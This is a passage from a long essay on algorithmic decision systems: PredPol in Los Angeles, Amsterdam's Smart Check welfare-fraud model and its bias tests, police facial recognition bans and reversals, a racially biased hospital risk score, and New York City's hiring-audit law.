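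Six months later the department dropped the software. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, reported by BuzzFeed News, Moore cited the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts during the pandemic, not the activists' concerns. He put the projected cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A year earlier the department had been getting PredPol free. It had no measured benefit to justify paying for the software, so its failure to evaluate PredPol may have contributed to the decision, though Moore did not say so.

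The LAPD continued to direct patrols by place. The guide to its new approach, Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing (LAPD, 2021), includes "Location-Based Enforcement" alongside neighbourhood policing and support for victims. It requires each area to assess every problem-solving effort, which PredPol's users had not done. But the assessments use the department's own crime data, so they are limited by the gaps in what police know.

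Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, went further. Its police had already stopped using the software, and in June 2020 the city council made it the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ban covers the practice, not only one company's product. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, later announced that it would close at the end of 2023. The Markup reported that another police technology firm, SoundThinking, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to a similar product, though without the source code of the old forecasting model. The Los Angeles memo would not stop the police there from buying that product.

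## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The Los Angeles police used PredPol for years without finding out whether it worked. Amsterdam was far more careful with Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications for signs of error or fraud. The city tested the model for bias, disclosed how it worked, consulted outsiders and ran a short trial on real applicants, then stopped using it because the results were poor.

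### The childcare scandal and the SyRI ruling

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to find likely fraud among parents claiming childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes because they could not pay the rent, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*.

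A court ruled against a second national system in February 2020. SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication") linked the files of municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority to produce "risk reports" on people or companies worth investigating. The files could cover a person's work, taxes, property, housing and fines. Between 2008 and 2014 the government used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects, mostly aimed at particular neighbourhoods. The government did not notify people about the risk reports, although they could ask.

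Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state over the SyRI law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges held that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life, which Article 8 of the convention protects. They found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so the law had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, but the court did not make it disclose the risk models it had used.

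The judges ruled on the SyRI law "in its current form" and did not ban governments from scoring welfare claimants. A city might meet their main objection by publishing its model and letting outsiders check it.

### What the model was meant to replace

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home.

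The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Its designers wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. They projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. These details come from *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article from a joint investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

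The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns from past cases how much each characteristic should raise or lower a person's score and adds up the effects. Staff could therefore see why an application received a high score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 to investigators, who made the decision.

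The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations that caseworkers had opened because the cases looked suspicious. More than half were therefore labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label was also vague. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. If they had judged migrants more harshly, the model would learn to do the same.

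### Approval from reviewers, rejection by recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and the *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's public Algorithm Register lists these assessments.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the model. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They used fewer characteristics and dropped age in response to its comments, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

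Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because its members were too afraid of another scandal. But the council's point about proportion did not depend on fear, because fraud was so rare that most accusations of it would be false. Smart Check's defenders could reply that it also looked for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

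Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in early 2023 that correcting the model for one group at a time could hide bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

### Tests, a correction and a pilot

The city defined bias as wrongly flagging a larger share of one group than of another. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 18% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of all Dutch applicants, it was biased against the non-Dutch.

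In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications, and investigators re-examined cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, whose errors fell more often on Dutch applicants and women.

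The analysts then reweighted the training data. Among past cases with real problems, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the opposite among cases without problems. This weakened the link the model had learned between faulty applications and traits common among non-Western applicants.

After the change, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts had not tried to correct any other bias. Lighthouse found that the change widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked for.

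From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The table shows which applicants each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal for Western and non-Western | Not corrected |
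| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed to improve efficiency. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to have a real problem as those caseworkers chose. The accuracy gain from the internal tests did not carry over to the pilot.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that continuing it would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

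### Why the fairness measures conflict

The city could have measured fairness in other ways. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

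The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

These results can coexist because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had applications that deserved investigation. A simpler example shows why different base rates cause a conflict. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, with 200 faulty applications in A and 100 in B, and a model finds half of the faulty applications in each group.

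| | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with flags as reliable as A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications flagged | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Sound applications flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 44% | 64% | 44% |

If the model wrongly flags 10% of sound applications in both groups, a flag is much less reliable in B, because fewer applications there are faulty. To make flags equally reliable, the model must wrongly flag only 4.4% of sound applications in B. People with sound applications in A are then more than twice as likely to face an investigation as those in B.

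The positive predictive value formula gives the same result. If two groups have the same S and F but different base rates p, their flags cannot be equally reliable unless the model never flags a sound application. Even a perfect model would flag twice as many people in A as in B, which breaks the rule of flagging equal shares of each group. Better engineering can shrink these gaps, but it cannot close all of them at once while the base rates differ.

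Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly because they harm the people who face them. It considered the reliability of flags mainly a matter of efficiency. This choice is defensible but political, and the elected city council never voted on it. Council members learned of the project only in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, thought the many protocols obscured questions such as when profiling is justified.

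The base rates were also uncertain, because city staff had decided which applications deserved investigation. If staff were quicker to find fault with migrants, part of the gap between 47% and 60% came from their judgments. Amsterdam therefore could not tell how much of the conflict reflected real differences between applicants.

### How much the pilot proved

De Koning and others on the team did not think the results were a reason to scrap Smart Check. They wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

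They had a reasonable case on sample size. At the Participation Council's 3% rate, only about 48 of the 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent. The gap between men and women could also have been partly chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the men and 120 of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in nine. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants, the same percentage gap would be less likely to arise by chance.

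Part of the poor performance was probably easy to fix. The 0.56 threshold was too low because faulty applications were far more common in the training data than among new applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thought the city could have raised it. The model would then have flagged fewer people, and a higher share of those flags would probably have been correct, so the pilot may have understated how well the model could perform.

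Raising the threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed. Because the city did not know the cause, it could not be confident that another correction would hold. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening.

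The city could have gone back to testing the model as it had in 2022, when investigators checked its choices without consequences for applicants. Fully investigating a random sample of applications would also have shown how common errors were among people whom caseworkers had never suspected. This work would have taken money and staff time, and IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city should have hired more people to work directly with residents instead.

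### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city had found them biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

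This is the best argument against treating the cancellation as a clear gain for applicants. But the pilot gives little reason to think they would have been better off with the model. The model showed the same pattern of bias as the caseworkers, led to more investigations and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind living costs and the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

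The city could also choose applicants at random, which would give everyone the same chance of an investigation. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every 100 random checks would fall on people who had committed no fraud. Caseworkers do better than that, although the comparison is rough because their investigations also turn up honest mistakes. With random selection, the city would therefore have to carry out many more checks to find the same number of problems, or accept finding fewer.

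### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) calls on governments to ban risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration. The ban would cover simple rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even when a person makes the final decision. Amnesty surveyed 133 academic publications and cites Amsterdam as a serious attempt at fairness that failed.

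Amnesty argues that nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so developers use poor proxies such as honest mistakes on a form. It also argues that the records reflect past discrimination, which no statistical correction can remove, and that fairness methods at best spread the harm more evenly. In its view, human review comes too late because the system has already treated the person as a suspect.

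The first argument is strong against models that claim to predict dishonesty but weaker against a model that looks for incorrect applications, since an investigator can check a form against a bank statement. Amsterdam's vague label made that distinction hard to maintain, but a better label might have helped. The argument about human review is sound but incomplete, because a caseworker's suspicion also puts people under investigation. Amnesty distinguishes scores based on group statistics from concrete signs in a person's own conduct. A caseworker could then still act on a contradiction in someone's papers, but a ban on profiling systems would not stop that caseworker from acting on prejudice.

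Amnesty's main opponent on method is Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that accepts profiling under strict conditions. It examined the criteria that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had used to look for misuse of grants for students living away from home. It found no statistical support for using a student's age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home did predict misuse, but it was so closely linked to migration background that Algorithm Audit judged it unsuitable too. Amnesty objects that such tests make profiling look scientific, and that even a random sample reflects an unequal society. Yet the audit rejected all three criteria, so strict conditions led to the same result here as a ban would have, though only after DUO had used the profile on students.

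A Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism reached a similar conclusion a month before Amnesty. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) urged the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. The committee found that evidence of profiling's added value was often missing. If the government continued anyway, the committee wanted it to test for discrimination in advance, show that there was none and keep monitoring. Amsterdam had done much of this testing, which is how it discovered that its model was failing.

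On 10 June, Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked the Dutch parliament to call on the government to carry out the committee's recommendations. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament that it would respond to the recommendations together with the committee's final report. In Amsterdam, Bodaar had already completely ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

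## Police facial recognition: bans, exceptions and reversals

Amsterdam dropped its fraud model because it did no better than the city's caseworkers. A ban on facial recognition is harder to defend, because the software improved greatly after the first bans. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments from using facial recognition, partly because early systems made more mistakes on women and darker-skinned people. The best systems now rarely make mistakes on good photographs.

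### Searching a database and scanning a crowd

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for another photograph and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold the operator sets, the software reports a match.

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database of photographs of known people, such as those taken on arrest. In live recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Live recognition is plainly screening. A retrospective search starts from a specific crime, but it also screens everyone in the database, because the software has to reject each innocent person.

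The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software of most major vendors, gives the arithmetic in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. If FMR is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match in a search for someone who is not there is:

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

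Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of people in a million.

| People in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 19 million | Almost 100% | 19 |

An error rate that would be excellent for unlocking a phone therefore produces a false match in most searches of a million people. Police can raise the match threshold to reduce false matches, but the software then misses more of the people they are looking for. The formula does not fit all software, because NIST found that a significant minority of search algorithms keep the rate of false matches steady as the database grows.

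American police have often searched without setting a minimum similarity score. The software returns a fixed number of faces, say the eight most similar, and an investigator looks through them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that if the suspect is not in the database, every face returned is a false positive. More accurate software can't change that, and it may make the investigator's job harder because the strangers it picks will look more like the suspect.

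### Accuracy then and now

The best-known early evidence was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The software did not identify anyone. NIST tested identification in 2019, using 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. In database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched, according to the trade publication ID Tech.

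Overall accuracy has since risen a great deal. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, demonstrated this with his own photographs in *Face Recognition* (2026). He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with photographs taken up to 17 years later, including one in full profile. Recent algorithms still ranked the right portrait first. He concluded that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is reasonably good. Blurred, tiny or steeply angled images are still difficult to match, and crime-scene cameras produce many of them.

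Accuracy has become less uneven in some products but not in all. In NIST's 2025 examples, one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 60 times as often as Eastern European women, and another did so about four times as often. These figures account for the number of women from each region in the test database. Small differences in error rates become larger when software searches a whole database. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and software that wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in ten million. If the person is not in the database, about 200 in 1,000 searches for women would produce a false match, compared with eight in 1,000 searches for men.

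Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested the systems that British police use or plan to use.

| Use | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live recognition, tested in 2023 | NEC | No significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above |
| Searches of the Police National Database, published in 2025 | Cognitec | False positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people |
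| Planned national search service, published in 2025 | Idemia | No false positives for any group across a range of thresholds |
| Live recognition, published in 2026 | Corsight | No significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 |

The Cognitec figures come from Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, and the Idemia result comes from Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports the Corsight test. That test also covered a lower threshold of 50, but the summary gives no finding for it. Tests can show that an error rate is close to zero, but not that it is exactly zero. Even so, the Idemia and Corsight results are strong evidence that developers can largely repair unequal error rates,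 at least at suitable settings.

### A repair that British police undid

British police partly fixed a biased facial recognition system in 2024, then reversed the fix. They use Cognitec software to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the software's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the next month.

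The higher threshold would have removed about 420 sets of possible matches per 1,000 searches, but the documents do not show how many of these included the right person. It may have been few, since the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted only 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2%, although Scottish police may use different settings and investigate a different mix of crimes. The chiefs' council faced a trade-off and accepted much higher error rates for black and Asian people, and the public did not find out for more than a year.

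The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not either, despite regular contact with the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing". The Home Office answered that trained officers check every result and that it had already bought the Idemia software. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

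### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By mid-2026, reporters and lawyers had linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. This count is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted.

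In the first case to become widely known, Detroit police ran a facial recognition search on a blurry still of a man stealing watches from a shop. The software returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

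A search like that should be expected to return wrong people, as it did here. The police failed because they did not look for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day. The line-up added almost no independent evidence, because the search had returned Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness who compared the line-up with the same video would naturally choose him too.

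Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that treated a facial recognition match only as a lead. In February 2023 its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match and a line-up. Nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The police chief blamed poor detective work, not the software.

Similar failures continue elsewhere. Florence, Kentucky, also had a leads-only policy in 2024, when one of its detectives had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to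 shield the detective from personal liability, which could give officers a stronger reason to follow such policies. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence beyond a match, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). In Jacksonville, Florida, police treated candidate results as grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

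Most of the fault in these cases therefore lies in how police use the technology. People are poor at comparing strangers' faces, which weakens the police defence that a person always checks the result. Grother cites an Australian study of software that screens passport applications. People choosing from its lists of similar adult faces made errors more than half the time, and passport officers did no better than students. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so training helps, but a detective who glances at a list is unlikely to have that training.

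### San Francisco's ban and searches by other forces

San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments to use facial recognition or to ask anyone else for results from it. The ordinance does not apply to businesses, residents or federal agencies. More than a dozen other cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

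Other forces still had the software. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, and none found a match. Police in Austin, Texas, where the council had passed a ban in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. New Jersey employers had evaded the state's polygraph law in the same way.

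The numbers are small, and known cases of evasion do not show that the bans failed. A few searches by a neighbouring police force are a much smaller intrusion than routine use by a large department. But a city has little power over neighbouring forces, and detectives who do each other favours leave few records. Nobody has measured how many crimes have gone unsolved because of the bans. San Francisco's police said that they were not using the technology when the ban passed, so they probably lost little at first, but the loss will have grown as the software improved. Unlike a moratorium, San Francisco's ordinance has no end date.

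### New Orleans and Virginia change course

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with violent crime rising and the police short of officers, the council allowed searches for suspects in serious crimes. Officers had to send photographs to a state centre with trained examiners, and the department had to report its use to the council.

Politico examined the department's records covering most of the following year and found that nine of 15 searches produced no match and three identified the wrong person. The searches led to one arrest. Nearly all the people searched for were black. With so few cases it is hard to judge accuracy, but the early benefit was clearly small.

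The larger problem was that police broke the new rules for two years before the public knew. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that since early 2023 New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras run by Project NOLA, a nonprofit. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, none of which appeared in the department's reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, and councillors then considered whether to legalise live use. The 34 arrests suggest that live recognition was more useful to the police than the searches the council had allowed.

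Virginia's reversal relied more directly on better technology. A 2021 law stopped local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, and a year later the legislature allowed it for a list of purposes. The software must have correctly identified at least 98% of people in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Police may not use it to track people in real time in public places, or use a match to justify a warrant, though a defendant may use a match as evidence of innocence.

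The 98% standard is less protective than it sounds because it measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, while wrongful arrests come from false matches. Software could pass that part of the test and still return the wrong person whenever the suspect is not in the database. The rule on warrants does more to prevent wrongful arrests, provided that officers do not evade it with a line-up like the one in the Williams case.

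### Detroit's conditions and the Rite Aid order

Williams sued Detroit, and under the June 2024 settlement, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put a photograph from a search into a line-up. The department must also train officers in the technology's risks and audit the cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The city paid Williams $300,000.

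These conditions are stricter than the leads-only policies in Detroit and Florence because they apply to the specific step at which officers went wrong. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. After that, the city will decide whether to keep the rules. The settlement binds only Detroit, and it does not reduce the number of people whose photographs the department can search.

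From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, found that the company had not tested the software's accuracy and had filled its watchlist with poor photographs. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more common in black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff followed customers, searched them or ordered them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

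In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced an order that bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and makes it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If the company later uses a similar system, it must test it and control the risks. The order is a moratorium followed by conditions, and it was based on Rite Aid's own conduct, so the commission did not have to decide whether shops in general can use the technology safely. It does not apply to other retailers, and it now has little practical effect because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025.

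### The objection that accuracy does not answer

Civil liberties groups object that facial recognition misidentifies people, especially women and people who are not white, and that when it works, it lets the police identify anyone in public. Better algorithms, strict match thresholds and independent evidence largely answer the first objection. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

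This second objection gets stronger as the software improves. A protester in a crowd has some protection if the software often fails, but almost none if it can recognise a face in profile after 17 years. People can leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked, but they can't easily hide their faces. Cameras can also record people without their knowledge, so police could search old footage to learn who attended a meeting or visited a clinic.

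How serious this is depends on how police use the technology. A retrospective search of arrest photographs can identify only people who have been arrested, including some who were never convicted. A search of driving licence photographs or images copied from social media can identify almost anyone. Live cameras check every passer-by, even if the system deletes faces that match no one.

The case for police facial recognition is that it can solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. A still from a camera may be the only evidence of who robbed a shop, and no officer can look through 19 million photographs. Britain's Home Office, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), says the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, though that figure does not show how many they would have caught anyway. Supporters can also point out that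 the alternative is often an eyewitness, who can be seriously wrong. According to the Innocence Project, a witness had identified the wrong person in about seven in ten of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Banning the software would leave that source of wrongful arrests in place.

Those arguments support targeted searches better than live scanning. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. London expanded its use of live recognition anyway. At the one-in-a-million error rate used above, a watchlist of 1,000 people would have produced about 500 false matches, so the system was very accurate. Other deployments may do better, since results depend on who is on the watchlist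 and where the cameras are.

A legislature that accepts the police case for searches but not for live scanning can treat the two differently, as Virginia did and as the EU did when it banned most live identification by police in public places. In the United States, members of Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and withhold some grants from states without matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Britain has chosen to allow both uses with conditions, and in November 2026 its government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use. The watchdog will need the power to see test results and threshold settings as soon as the police do, because the existing regulator learned of the Cognitec bias more than a year after police chiefs did.

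## Systems kept in use: a hospital risk score, hiring audits and AI prescribing

Facial recognition has stayed in use in many places because better software and stricter rules addressed some of the objections to it. Reform or conditions also kept other systems in use, with very different results. Researchers found a racial bias in a hospital risk score and helped its developer reduce it. New York City let employers keep using hiring software if they had it audited. Utah has allowed AI to prescribe medicine under staged supervision.

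### A score that predicted cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give the sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Software scores patients to decide who should get a place. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

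One widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its developer used cost as a proxy for illness because insurers already had the billing data. But the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives the link between race and income as one reason, since people on low incomes find it harder to get care even when they are insured. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other misses appointments because they can't get time off work and costs $7,000. The score would rank the first patient as needier even though both are equally sick.

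*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) exposed the problem using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The researchers had both the scores and the medical records, which outsiders rarely get, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. Among those rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, and test results showed that their illnesses were less well controlled.

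The researchers then found that the score predicted costs no less accurately for Black patients. The developer had built an accurate predictor of the wrong quantity. An audit that compared the predictions only with later costs would have found no bias.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also calculated that the Black share of the hospital's highest-risk group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if the group had been filled so that Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This calculation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a prediction can only approximate, so 46.5% is better read as the size of the gap than as what a new model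 would achieve.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new score reduced that gap by 84%.

What happened in hospitals is harder to establish. The study did not name the product, but journalists identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth. New York State's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. Optum called the findings misleading and said that cost was only one of many measures in the product. The evidence of repair comes from tests of a corrected score, and there is no public count of the hospitals that adopted one.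 *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original finding covers a single algorithm at a single hospital.

Still, this fault could be repaired, unlike those in drug-crime forecasting. The developer already had the data for a better target, because the same records contained both bills and diagnoses. Researchers could measure the gap by comparing scores with illness, and anyone with the records could check whether a new version had closed it. They do not need much data for this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a method that picked the least biased of three targets (chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

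Diagnoses are an imperfect target too. Doctors can only diagnose patients who turn up, so a score based on chronic conditions may still understate the needs of people who seldom get care. The remaining error is smaller, though, and the score is used to offer help. A patient it misses loses a place in a programme, which is serious, but nobody accuses or searches them.

A system's errors can also go unmeasured for years, even when measuring them is possible. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers evaluated it. They found that, across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed because they see one alert at a time, which is not enough to judge an error rate.

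### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, is meant to make such checks compulsory. It bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

An independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people of one race or sex divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

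The ratio does not measure how well the software finds good employees. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. The law also sets no minimum ratio.

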